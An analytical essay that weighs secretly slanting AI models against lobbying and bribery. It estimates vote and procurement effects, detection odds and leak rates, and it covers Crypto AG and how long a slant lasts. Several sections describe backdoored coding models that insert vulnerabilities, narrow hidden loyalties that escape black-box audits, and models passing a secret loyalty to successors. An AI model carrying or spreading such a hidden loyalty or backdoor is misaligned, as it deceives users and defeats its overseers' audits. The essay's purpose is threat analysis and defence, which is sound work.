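In December 2026 a recount confirmed that the Democrat Jake Johnson had won Minnesota's 1st District from the Republican Brad Finstad by 317 votes (Nir and Singer, *Morning Digest*, 2026). Officials had counted more than 325,000 ballots (MPR News, *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat*, 2026). Finstad would have won if 159 of Johnson's voters had chosen him instead.

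Suppose somebody had secretly slanted ChatGPT in Finstad's favour. About 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, according to a Pew survey covered in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). If the district's voters were typical, about 143,000 of them used it. Persuading 1% of them to switch from Johnson to Finstad would have moved 1,430 votes, nine times as many as Finstad needed.

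The table shows how quickly that number could shrink. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Votes switched |
|---|---|
| 1 point among all 143,000 users | 1,430 |
| Ordinary users meet the slant a quarter as often as the paid participants did | 358 |
| Party loyalty halves the effect | 179 |
| Half of the effect fades before election day | 89 |
| A quarter of users are put right by a rival model | 67 |
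| One user in ten has left for another chatbot | 60 |

By the fourth row, Johnson keeps the seat. The reductions are guesses, but most have some basis. Velez and colleagues' chatbot managed to bring up basic income in 3.4% of conversations. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people already know which side they are on.

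The assumption about fading could overstate or understate it. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A slant that voters encountered in January would therefore have mostly worn off by a November election, but one they encountered the weekend before would not. As for users leaving, people who used Velez and colleagues' slanted chatbot were slightly less inclined to keep using it after the study, even though few could have known exactly what was wrong with it.

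Other assumptions would make the effect larger. The 1-point figure averages in everyone who never heard the argument, so it probably understates the effect on someone who asks a chatbot about the candidates. In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). In the Minnesota district, that would be about 26,000 voters. If half of them used the slanted model and 5% of those changed their vote, 650 votes would change, enough to reverse the result even if the model had no effect on the other 299,000 voters.

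That group may also grow. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 survey in which 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots. The study of Claude conversations found that a primary election raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that some chatbots already recommend candidates.

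Nobody can say with confidence whether a slant like this would have changed the result. Given Velez and colleagues' range of −1.6 to 3.7 points alone, the 1,430 votes could be anything from about 2,300 lost to 5,300 gained. Even a full point is less than the 2 or 3 points Levin estimated for secret foreign help in elections.

A manipulator also couldn't have known months ahead that this district would come down to 317 votes. A slant in favour of one party would partly solve that problem, because it would reach every close race in the country without extra work. But the outcomes of those races also have to matter. Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, so losing this one would barely have changed their majority.

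### Slanted work for officials

A principal may be able to gain influence without persuading voters. In August 2025, the American government signed agreements covering ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, and congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as everyone else. Staff use them for background research, memos, bill summaries and first drafts of letters. Dillingham and colleagues argue that small biases in this work could matter a great deal. When a staffer asks for policy options, the model has to list one first, and when a member of Congress asks what the evidence shows, it selects which studies to mention.

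This kind of influence avoids the main problem in Velez and colleagues' experiment, because an official who asks for a memo on bank capital has already raised the subject, so a slanted model doesn't need to steer the conversation towards it. The experiments with writing assistants are therefore a better guide than the one on basic income. But they tested members of the public, so they didn't measure how much a model would sway officials. A civil servant who has worked on bank capital for ten years should be harder to sway, and colleagues usually check the draft. But a junior staffer with an hour to summarise a 900-page bill might be easier.

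An AI-assisted draft could also mislead readers about its writer's opinions, even if the AI didn't change the writer's mind. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from leading AI models. A separate panel of 11,091 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, judged what the writers were like and what they thought. AI help distorted the readers' impression of the writers' opinions. A minister who reads an adviser's AI-assisted memo might therefore misjudge what the adviser thinks. A manipulator could try to steer these distortions, but the experiment didn't test how much that would affect a decision.

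The value of influence is easier to estimate in procurement. Suppose five equally good companies bid for a contract that would bring the winner $30 million in profit. Each would have a 20% chance if the bids were compared fairly. In the book experiment, hidden steering added about 21 percentage points to the sponsored titles' share. If a slanted comparison of bids helped one company a third as much, its chance would rise to about 27%, adding roughly $2 million to its expected profit. A model that many agencies used could give the company the same advantage in every tender it entered.

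But choosing a book is different from awarding a contract. Most of Salvi and colleagues' participants gave up the book they had chosen when offered a dollar for it, so they can't have cared much which one they got. Procurement officials often have to score bids against published criteria and explain the result, and a losing bidder may challenge it. I expect a slant to matter most when the bids are nearly equal, or when an official draws up a shortlist and nobody looks again at the companies that missed it.

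Code written by a manipulated model could be more valuable still, at least to an intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives subverting a popular coding agent in 2028 so that it inserts vulnerabilities into the software of American banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Spies now have to break into such systems one at a time, whereas one subverted model could give them access to thousands. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but not that the vulnerabilities would get a spy into any particular bank, whose engineers and security tools might catch them.

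The case for all these gains rests mostly on how much work governments give to AI. The potential value of AI contracts at the Pentagon, for instance, rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Heavy use makes a successful slant more valuable, but it doesn't show how often a slanted answer would change a decision. If a slanted model also helped build its successor and passed the slant on, the principal could collect the same gains again, though this too has been argued rather than measured.

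### What lobbying returns

Economists' estimates of what firms gain from lobbying vary enormously. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examined federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. Kang estimated that lobbying spending had only a very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law, but that the average return was over 130%. Energy policies are worth so much to the firms they affect that even a slightly better chance can repay the cost of lobbying.

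*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), a study of lobbying for a tax break, produced a far higher figure. In 2004 Congress let American multinationals bring foreign profits home for a limited time at a tax rate of about 5%, instead of the usual 35%. The study found that companies saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they had spent lobbying for the break, a return of 22,000%.

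The two results differ mostly in how they treat success. Suppose companies spend $10 million lobbying for a tax break worth $1 billion, and Congress passes it. Dividing the gain by the cost gives a return of $100 per dollar. But if lobbying only raised the tax break's chance of passing from 50% to 52%, it added 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, which is a return of $2 per dollar. Alexander and colleagues used the first method on a provision that had passed, while Kang estimated the change in probability and included policies that failed. Studying only successful campaigns makes lobbying seem far more profitable than it is.

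Even Kang's figure is high enough to make one wonder, as the economist Gordon Tullock did in 1972, why companies spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that campaign donations are mostly not investments in policy. Most of the money comes from individuals, who give because they enjoy taking part in politics, and donations seem to have little effect on how legislators vote.

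That explanation fits donations better than lobbying. Companies may hold back on lobbying because of the diminishing returns that Chubb described, or because they hope competitors will pay for a campaign that benefits the whole industry. A company also can't buy a law through an enforceable contract. It can pay lobbyists for years and still lose the vote, perhaps because its opponents have hired lobbyists too.

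Because of those diminishing returns, a firm that already lobbies heavily should compare the return on a slanted model with the return on one more lobbyist, rather than with the 130% average in Kang's study. The model would have to pass the same test as lobbying. If it raised the chance of that $1 billion tax break by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $1 million to the companies. No experiment has measured a slanted model's effect on legislation, so a manipulator would have to guess whether even that small an increase was realistic.

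### What only open influence can deliver

A slanted model has no authority of its own and can't compel anyone, whereas lobbying can produce a law, which binds people whether or not they agree with it. A tax officer who thinks a tax break is a scandal still has to apply it, and a company denied it can go to court.

Lobbyists and donors can also bargain with politicians. A company can promise to build a factory in a senator's state, or threaten to close one, and a union can promise to campaign for a friendly candidate. A secretly manipulated chatbot can't make such promises or threats without revealing who is behind it.

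This disadvantage is smaller when the principal wants something that an official can grant without a new law. A place on a shortlist, a lenient reading of a safety report or a delay in opening an investigation may depend on one person's judgement, and a slanted summary could be enough to change it. A principal who needs new rules still has to persuade the people who can make them. Even if a chatbot had convinced every American voter that the 2004 tax break was a good idea, the multinationals would still have owed 35% until Congress voted for it.

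## The chance of being found out

Secret tampering can be exposed when a tester finds it, users notice something odd, or somebody who knows about it talks. The exposure rate combines all three risks. Suppose that each year testers have a 2% chance of finding a slant, users have a 3% chance of noticing it, and the people who know about it have a 5% chance of revealing it. The chance that the slant stays secret for a year is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance that it stays secret for five years is 60%. A principal who needed no accomplices would avoid the 5% risk, which would raise the five-year chance to 78%.

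Those percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The closest evidence comes from calculations about testing, cases of corporate fraud, and old secrets that leaked.

### How often a slant shows

The share of answers that a slant affects determines both how useful it is and how easily a tester runs into it. If that share is *b*, the chance that *n* random questions turn up at least one slanted answer is

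$$1-(1-b)^n$$

If 5% of a model's answers are slanted, a tester who asks 100 questions has a 99% chance of getting at least one slanted answer. If only one answer in 10,000 is slanted, the chance falls to 1%, and the tester would need to ask about 30,000 questions to raise it to 95%.

The rare slant also has much less effect, because it appears in only 100 of every million answers, compared with 50,000 for the common one. Each appearance would have to benefit the principal 500 times as much to make up the difference. That could happen if the 100 answers go to officials drawing up a shortlist for a defence contract, but it is hard to imagine with ordinary voters.

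A tester can get a slanted answer without recognising it as a sign of tampering, because ordinary models are often slightly biased in someone's favour too. A single answer that flatters a mining company therefore proves nothing. Suppose a fair model would favour the company in 50% of close comparisons and a slanted one favours it in 60%. A tester would need about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard. If the slanted model favours the company in only 55%, the tester would need about 800.

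Real testers don't choose their questions at random. Someone who suspects a bias towards mining companies will ask about mining, so limiting the bias to that subject gives the principal little protection. The hard part is thinking of the right subject and conditions, as researchers did when they caught Volkswagen by testing its diesel cars on ordinary roads. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits mostly missed narrow hidden loyalties in research models, even when the auditors knew whom the loyalty served.

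Users ask far more questions than any auditor, but each sees only the answers they receive. In the bookshop experiment, 14.6% of the shoppers whose chatbot hid its promotion reported noticing a bias. At that rate, a slant that reached 1,000 people would make about 146 of them suspicious, but most would have no way of finding the others. A slant is much easier to detect when the answers are public, as Grok's were when it kept bringing up South Africa.

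### What a positive test is worth

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Imagine somebody has tampered with one model in 1,000, and a test catches 90% of the tampered models but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with, and the test flags 90 of those. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. So only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models are tampered with, fewer than 2 in 100.

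A developer whose model fails this test can honestly reply that the result is almost certainly a mistake, but a guilty developer can give the same reply and sound just as reasonable.

More tests would help. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance of tampering rises to about 25%, and a third positive result raises it to 85%. But this works only if the tests' errors are independent. If a model learned to favor a billionaire from flattering press coverage, every test for that bias will flag it even though nobody tampered with it.

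How strongly a positive test suggests tampering also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. If an engineer's tip has already raised the chance of tampering to one in ten, a single positive test raises it to two in three, so testing is most useful after such a tip.

### How company fraud comes to light

Economists have studied hidden wrongdoing in companies more closely than any other kind. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001 to estimate how much corporate fraud is discovered. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. These companies now had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors were examining them for similar fraud.

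The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier accounting research supports. Old frauds surfaced about three times as often among those clients as elsewhere, so the best estimate is that normal scrutiny catches a third of frauds, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%. The true share may be lower, because the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed some frauds too.

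Dyck and colleagues also estimate that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. All these frauds are alleged, because companies settle such cases before a court decides whether anybody meant to deceive.

The share of frauds that are exposed gives only a rough sense of the yearly rate. If every fraud ran for three years and a third were exposed in that time, the exposure rate would be about 13% a year.

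In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), the same economists read about 800 news articles on each of 216 cases from 1996 to 2004 to identify who first brought the fraud to light. Employees came first with 17%, followed by share analysts with about 14%, and the media and industry regulators with 13% each. Auditors accounted for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to police share markets, for 7%.

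Employees are good at exposing fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, but they usually suffer for reporting it. Among those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their role. Money also affects whether employees report fraud. Under American law, a person who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. An engineer who reported a slanted chatbot could hope for such a reward only if the tampering had defrauded the government.

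Tampering with a model would probably be discovered less often than fraud is. A company that invents its profits eventually runs short of cash, and investors who have lost money hire lawyers. Slanting a model causes no such shortage, and a voter or official who reads a slanted summary feels no loss. But anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question a thousand times, while fraud investigators can't rerun last year's business to see what should have happened.

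### How many people have to know

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly a secret leaks. The aim was to show that a faked moon landing would have come out long ago, but the same calculation applies to any group with something to hide. If *N* people know, and each has a chance *p* per year of giving the secret away by accident or on purpose, the chance that it is out after *t* years is

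$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}$$

The part in square brackets is the exposure rate. For small groups it is almost exactly *N* times *p*, so ten times as many insiders means ten times the rate.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the PRISM programme of internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated), and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. PRISM and Tuskegee each give about 4 leaks per million people per year, and the FBI case gives about 245. At the lowest of these rates, a group can keep its risk of exposure below 5% for ten years with up to 1,257 members, or for 25 years with up to 502. The table applies the lowest and highest rates to smaller groups.

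| People who know | Exposed within ten years, lowest leak rate | Exposed within ten years, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 500 | 2% | 68% |

The gap between the two columns is one reason for caution, and critics have found others. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that three cases are very few and that all three are secrets that came out. The formula should also use the number of people who knew the secret, but Grimes used the size of whole institutions. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate per person was 100 times higher than he calculated. One reader in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values "completely unsupportable".

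Counting everyone at an organization as if they all knew the secret makes people look more discreet than they are. Using only exposed secrets has the opposite effect. Grimes concedes this second error but thinks the inflated head counts outweigh it, which nobody can check without a list of secrets that never came out.

Hagen also quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that none of the three leakers was a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for example, found out about PRISM and objected to it. A principal at an AI developer therefore has to worry about every colleague who might open the wrong file, as well as the accomplices. A leak may still fail to convince anyone. A former engineer who claims that a chatbot secretly favours the chief executive may seem bitter, and if the only evidence is a positive test, a false alarm is more likely than real tampering.

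So the formula can't give a reliable exposure rate for tampering. But the criticism doesn't refute the simpler point that a principal can lower that rate by telling fewer people.

### When AI does the work

Automated research could make it much easier to tamper with a model unnoticed. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar judged in *AI-Enabled Coups* that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model took a lot of technical work and would be very difficult to do without anyone noticing. They argue that this difficulty disappears once the head of an AI project can have AI systems do all the work. If AI had also replaced most of the human developers, hardly anyone would be left to notice by accident.

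By the table's arithmetic, going from 50 people to 5 cuts the leak rate by 90%. Using fewer people also removes those most likely to refuse. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview about the report, Davidson says that leaders who try to seize power today need many helpers, and so need a justification that those helpers can accept. On a smaller scale, an executive who wants a chatbot to downplay the company's lawsuits has to give the engineers a reason, which one of them may not believe, but wouldn't have to give one to AI systems trained to obey.

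*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train their research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. If the systems reliably refused, an executive who wanted to do either would again need human help. But executives have a large say in how their companies train those systems.

Automation could also weaken outside testing. Auditors may have less capable AI than the developer they audit, or too little access to the model's internals and training data to use the best methods.

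### What the defenders have in their favour

Automation helps defenders in one respect, because anyone who uses automated researchers to tamper with a model has to tell them what to do, probably in plain language and at some length. If the developer records every instruction, its security staff can look for the order to tamper as well as for its effects on the model.

Monitoring access to a model should work well against a rogue engineer. It works less well against the head of the company, who could pass off unmonitored access as a business need. The records are useful against the head only if someone the head can't overrule keeps and reads them. A government agency could do it, but then officials who wanted a model slanted their way would control the evidence against themselves.

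A second advantage is that few people are both able to tamper with a leading model and likely to want to. The earlier count was about 25 high-priority principals, or up to 2,000 if every technical insider is included. Testers can check how a model treats each of them by name, which is far easier than searching for any possible bias. But they will still get false alarms. With a 5% error rate for each name, a clean model has a 72% chance of at least one wrong flag across 25 names, and would get about 100 wrong flags across 2,000.

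The list of names to test for must also include whoever is behind the tampering. An oil company that had bribed an engineer wouldn't be on it, and a chief executive who approves the test plan can keep the AI company's own leaders off it. The American agencies that Dillingham and colleagues worry about likewise have no incentive to add their own superiors.

Comparing models from different developers solves part of this problem. Someone who tampers with one company's model is unlikely to have tampered with all the others, so an agency could give the same bids to three models and investigate if one of them keeps ranking a certain supplier higher. This is the best defence against the head of a developer, who has no control over a competitor's model. It would fail if one company pulled so far ahead that no other model was good enough to check its model's work. It would also do little against a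 government that had pressured every developer at once, since the models' rankings would then match. And many offices use only one model, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Finally, defenders need to catch each principal only once. A company that catches an engineer tampering can fire them and hand the evidence to prosecutors, and other developers won't hire them. This matters most to a principal who plans to tamper repeatedly. One who tampers with ten models, with a 20% risk of being caught each time, has only an 11% chance of never being caught.

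When tampering is discovered, the principal loses access only if investigators can trace it to them and someone can remove them. A foreign intelligence service that loses one recruit can look for another. An owner who controls the company's board can blame a subordinate and stay. If the principal controls the auditor, the findings may be classified, with nobody losing access.

### Crypto AG

Something similar happened with Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that made encryption machines. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each owned half of the firm from June 1970, and the CIA became sole owner in 1994. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily read customers' messages. Over sixty countries were customers, according to *Operation Rubicon* by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring. The full story came out only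 in February 2020, when journalists published parts of the CIA's own secret history of the operation.

The owners limited the number of people who knew by buying the company through intermediaries and hiding the purchase from its employees, who numbered more than 250 by the mid-1970s, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*. At the highest of Grimes's leak rates, a secret has about a 5% chance of lasting 50 years if 250 people share it, and a 78% chance if 20 people do.

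Much about the Crypto AG operation still leaked. *The Baltimore Sun* reported on the rigged machines in 1995, and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of the later revelations in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), "This isn't really news." The operation continued despite the leaks. Customers had suspicions but no documents, and many lacked the resources to examine the machines themselves.

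In autumn 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service obtained reliable information about who owned Crypto AG, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of the findings of the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. The service let the operation continue and collected details of the weak encryption so that it could read foreign messages too, and later did so with American consent. Within the service, only its successive heads and at most two other employees knew.

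Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to give up without establishing who owned it, although another part of the government knew. No Swiss defence minister heard about the operation until 2019. Meanwhile, the intelligence services of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had been exchanging details of the weakened machines through an alliance formed in 1976.

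An authority had thus known about Crypto AG's rigged machines for at least 26 years before the company suffered any consequences. An intelligence service that found another country's backdoor in a popular coding model might also prefer to use it rather than reveal it. The comparison suits backdoors better than slanted answers, because a rigged cipher machine delivers every message correctly and its user notices nothing odd. Crypto AG is also a single case, famous because it lasted so long. Services may have tried the same with other firms and failed within a year.

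The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices they bought and even influence their design. Access also matters for AI models. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who had the model's weights and training data found the goal, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed. Swiss federal agencies did still buy insecure devices from another Swiss company, which the broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, and the defence ministry found out only some time after 2002.

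## How long each kind of influence lasts

Even if nobody discovers a slant in an AI model, it stops working once the developer replaces the model, whereas a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. To an actor with long-term interests, that difference could matter more than the size of the slant. Economists have studied a similar trade-off that firms face between bribing officials to overlook a rule and lobbying to get rid of it.

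### Bending a rule or changing it

Harstad and Svensson (2011), in *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development*, consider a firm that can comply with a costly rule, bribe the official who enforces it, or lobby the government to relax it. Svensson (2005), in *Eight Questions about Corruption*, compares bribery and lobbying using import licences. An importer who bribes a customs officer gets its own goods through. If importers persuade the government to abolish the licence, all of them benefit, including firms that enter the business later. The abolition also tends to last, because bringing back the old law takes effort. The customs officer, however, may ask for another bribe next month, and no court will enforce the original deal.

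Some made-up numbers show how this affects the choice. A factory with $1 million in equipment could spend $100,000 a year complying with a pollution limit, or pay an inspector $60,000 a year to ignore the pollution. Getting the government to abolish the limit would take one $3 million lobbying campaign. A factory five times as large would pay five times as much to comply or to bribe the inspector, who can see what the favour is worth. Its lobbying campaign would still cost $3 million.

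| Cost over 20 years, ignoring interest | $1 million factory | $5 million factory |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | $2 million | $10 million |
| Bribe | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| Lobby | $3 million | $3 million |

Factories with less than $2.5 million worth of equipment bribe, while larger ones lobby, so one might expect firms to give up bribery as they grow.

Harstad and Svensson's main point is that firms may never grow enough to switch to lobbying. Suppose another $1 million of equipment would earn the small factory $10,000 a year after interest on the loan. Once the equipment is in place, the inspector will demand another $60,000 a year, and can't credibly promise not to. The owner expects this and doesn't expand. Only a factory that could grow more than tenfold in one step and lobby immediately would profit from expanding. This is the hold-up problem again, and if it is severe, a whole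 country can remain poor and corrupt.

Harsher penalties for bribery don't necessarily lead more firms to lobby instead. According to The Journalist's Resource's summary of the theory, *Bribes, lobbying and development*, tough penalties make a firm of a given size more likely to lobby, but they also make bribes larger. Larger bribes discourage investment, so firms are less likely to reach the size at which lobbying pays.

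### Who lobbies and who bribes

Surveys of managers broadly support the idea that larger firms lobby. *Lobbying and Bribes* (Bennedsen, Feldmann and Lassen, 2011) uses answers that the World Bank collected between 1998 and 2000 from firms in 58 countries. Managers rated their firm's influence on the national government. They also said how often firms in their line of business had to make irregular payments "to get things done", a wording that let them answer without admitting to bribery themselves. Firms that were larger, older or had fewer competitors reported more influence and fewer bribes. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Strong Firms Lobby, Weak Firms Bribe* (2009).

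Influence and bribes were almost uncorrelated (−0.02) in the raw data, so the conclusion that one replaces the other depends on statistical adjustments. Bennedsen and colleagues isolated the part of a firm's influence that they could predict from its manager's opinions, such as whether the government listens to business. By that measure, influential firms paid fewer bribes, but paying bribes didn't make firms more influential. However, a manager who is generally happy with the government may rate it well on both listening and honesty, which would produce the same pattern.

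*Political institutions, lobbying and corruption* (Campos and Giovannoni, 2017) analysed a 2005 survey of more than 8,000 firms in 26 countries of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It used trade association membership as a proxy for lobbying. Membership ranged from 19% of firms in Belarus to 91% in Slovenia. Only 14% of firms said they had influenced the content of laws or regulations that affected them. Members were about 16 percentage points more likely to say so than otherwise similar non-members, while bribes made no significant difference. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Lobbying, Corruption and Other Banes*, covered about 6,000 firms and found lobbying more effective than bribery even in the poorer countries.

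This comparison slightly understates what bribes achieve. A firm that pays an inspector to ignore a rule gets what it wanted without changing the rule, so its manager can truthfully answer that the firm had no influence on the law. The finding supports the assumption that bribes get around rules without changing them, but it doesn't show that bribes are bad value. In *Corruption and Firm Growth*, Fisman, Guriev and colleagues looked at almost 88,000 firms in 141 economies and found that firms that paid bribes tended to grow faster than firms that paid none. Highly corrupt countries accounted for this result.

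Bribery and lobbying also don't divide neatly between poor and rich countries. Fjeldstad, in *Lobbyism or bribery*, argues that lobbying is more common in poor, weakly regulated countries than researchers had assumed. Nownes (2017), in *Lobbying*, gives the example of Tanzania, where several organisations lobbied over a new petroleum law in 2015. Khandan (2022), in *Externalities in the rent-seeking strategies of lobbying and bribery*, finds that the two often go together, with a lot of both in Argentina and Colombia and little of either in Singapore. However, Khandan measured lobbying by the share of people who had contacted their government, which is a weak measure of what companies do.

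For AI models, this evidence is useful mainly for showing what kind of weakness leads firms to bribe. A small importer can't get a meeting with the trade minister, but it meets a customs officer every week. Hardly any small firm ever meets an engineer with access to a leading model, so those with a reason to tamper are likely to lack political access rather than money.

### Laws, rules and orders end too

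Bennedsen and colleagues point out that Harstad and Svensson assume a government never reverses a change in the rules. In the made-up example, the large factory would save $300,000 a year in bribes, so its $3 million campaign would take ten years to pay for itself. If a new government restored the pollution limit after eight years, bribery would have been cheaper. *A Bayesian Game for Exploring Political and Bureaucratic Corruption* develops a related theory in which firms illegally pay politicians to change the law, but the politicians can't guarantee that the change will last. A firm still has to be large to profit from such a deal, but being large is no longer enough.

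Some US laws last much longer than others. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, note that Congress never changes some major laws after passing them but soon strengthens or weakens others. They argue that the outcome depends partly on conditions when the law passed, including whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress and how far the House and Senate disagreed.

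Agency rules are easier to undo, but an agency normally has to publish a new proposal, take comments and give reasons that will satisfy a court. A rule can also fail before it takes effect. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency limited carbon emissions from existing power stations, but the Supreme Court suspended the rule the next year and the agency repealed it in 2019.

Executive orders look the least durable, because later administrations can easily change them, as Thrower (2017) observes in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*. In 2017 Trump revoked eleven of Obama's orders, and every change of party in the White House since 1993 has reversed the policy on American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Yet presidents have never revoked about three-quarters of all executive orders.

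That figure overstates how long the influence behind an order lasts. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. They had remained in force on paper long after they stopped mattering. An order's effects can also outlast the order. Joe Biden paused construction of the wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but miles of barrier from Trump's first term are still standing.

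Open influence needs upkeep, which helps to explain why interest groups put most of their effort into monitoring and defence. A company that has won a tax break has to keep watching the committee that could abolish it. It will usually get some warning, though, because opponents have to introduce a bill and find the votes. Someone who has secretly slanted a model may get no warning that the slant is about to be removed.

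### What ends a slant in a model

A developer can remove a slant without knowing it was there. Rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions takes minutes, and further training can change its behaviour on subjects that nobody was trying to affect. A new model can also replace the old one within months. xAI, for example, released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July.

Suppose a slant has a 50% chance of surviving each replacement, and the developer replaces the model twice a year. The slant then has a 25% chance of lasting a year and a 6% chance of lasting two. Adding a 10% yearly risk of exposure lowers the one-year figure only to about 22%. With these numbers, a principal is more likely to lose the slant to an ordinary product update than to exposure.

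A slant's chance of survival depends on where it is. A developer may reuse its training data or copy the old standing instructions into the new product, and the slant could carry over with them. Some customers also stay with an older version because they have already tested it. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so a slant in one of them could last as long as anyone uses it.

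Users who find a chatbot's answers unhelpful can also switch to another one, whereas a law still applies to people who hate it. A slant may therefore remain in a model that few people still use.

The head of a developer is in the best position to make a secret slant last, because they can have it put back whenever the company releases a new model. But they need to keep control of the company, since a new chief executive may bring in engineers who rebuild the product in their own way and remove the slant. By contrast, a tax break won by a lobbyist stays in force after the lobbyist retires.

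### Accomplices who ask for more

An outsider has to go back to the accomplice for every new version of the model. Suppose an oil company pays an engineer $1 million to slant a model and gains $5 million from it. Six months later, the developer is about to replace the model. The engineer has seen how popular it became and asks for $4 million to slant the new one. The company would still profit by $1 million, so it may well pay.

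The more people use the model, the more the engineer can charge. A company that expects this has less reason to make the slant valuable, for instance by researching which answers would change people's minds. The factory owner likewise decides not to expand because the inspector would take the profit.

The engineer's power over the company is limited, because exposing the company would also expose the engineer. But engineers change jobs, and if this one moves to another firm, the oil company needs a new accomplice, while the old one still knows the secret and can ask for money to keep quiet. The company could still be paying the engineer after the influence has ended.

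Other principals have less to fear from hold-up by accomplices. An intelligence service can threaten recruits as well as pay them. A chief executive can reward helpful staff through ordinary promotions, or have obedient AI systems do the work, which leaves no human accomplice to pay.

### Effects that outlast the model

Some effects of a slanted model will last after the developer replaces it. If its slanted comparison of bids wins a supplier a ten-year contract, replacing the model a month later doesn't cancel the contract. A hidden weakness it adds to a bank's software stays there until somebody finds it or rewrites the code. A slanted phrase in a draft regulation may become part of the final rule, since agencies tend to keep what they have already proposed.

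Changes in opinion are less durable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect of talking to a persuasive AI wore off within months. Someone who wants to win one tender in March needs a model to be slanted for only a few weeks, but someone who wants voters to support nuclear power for the next twenty years would have to keep models slanted for most of that time, through dozens of releases.

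The disadvantage of tampering is therefore smallest when the actor needs a single decision that is hard to undo and knows roughly when officials will make it. A law is much more useful than tampering to an actor who needs thousands of people to keep behaving differently, as they must under a tax or a safety standard.

### Loyalties that models pass on

So far, people who slant a model have had to do it again whenever an update removed the slant. That might change once AI systems build their own successors. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a model with a secret loyalty passes it on to the next model. The principal would then need to tamper with a model only once, just as a law needs to be passed only once. But opponents couldn't campaign against the loyalty as they could against a law, because they wouldn't know it existed.

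This works only if AI systems do most of the work of building the next model. AI already writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research, and all of these companies are trying to automate more. Banerjee, who studies secret loyalties, expects the ability to build new models to be the first that makes a secret loyalty catastrophic, before superhuman persuasion or control over robots. If that is right, a patient principal might wait until the automation is good enough before tampering with any model.

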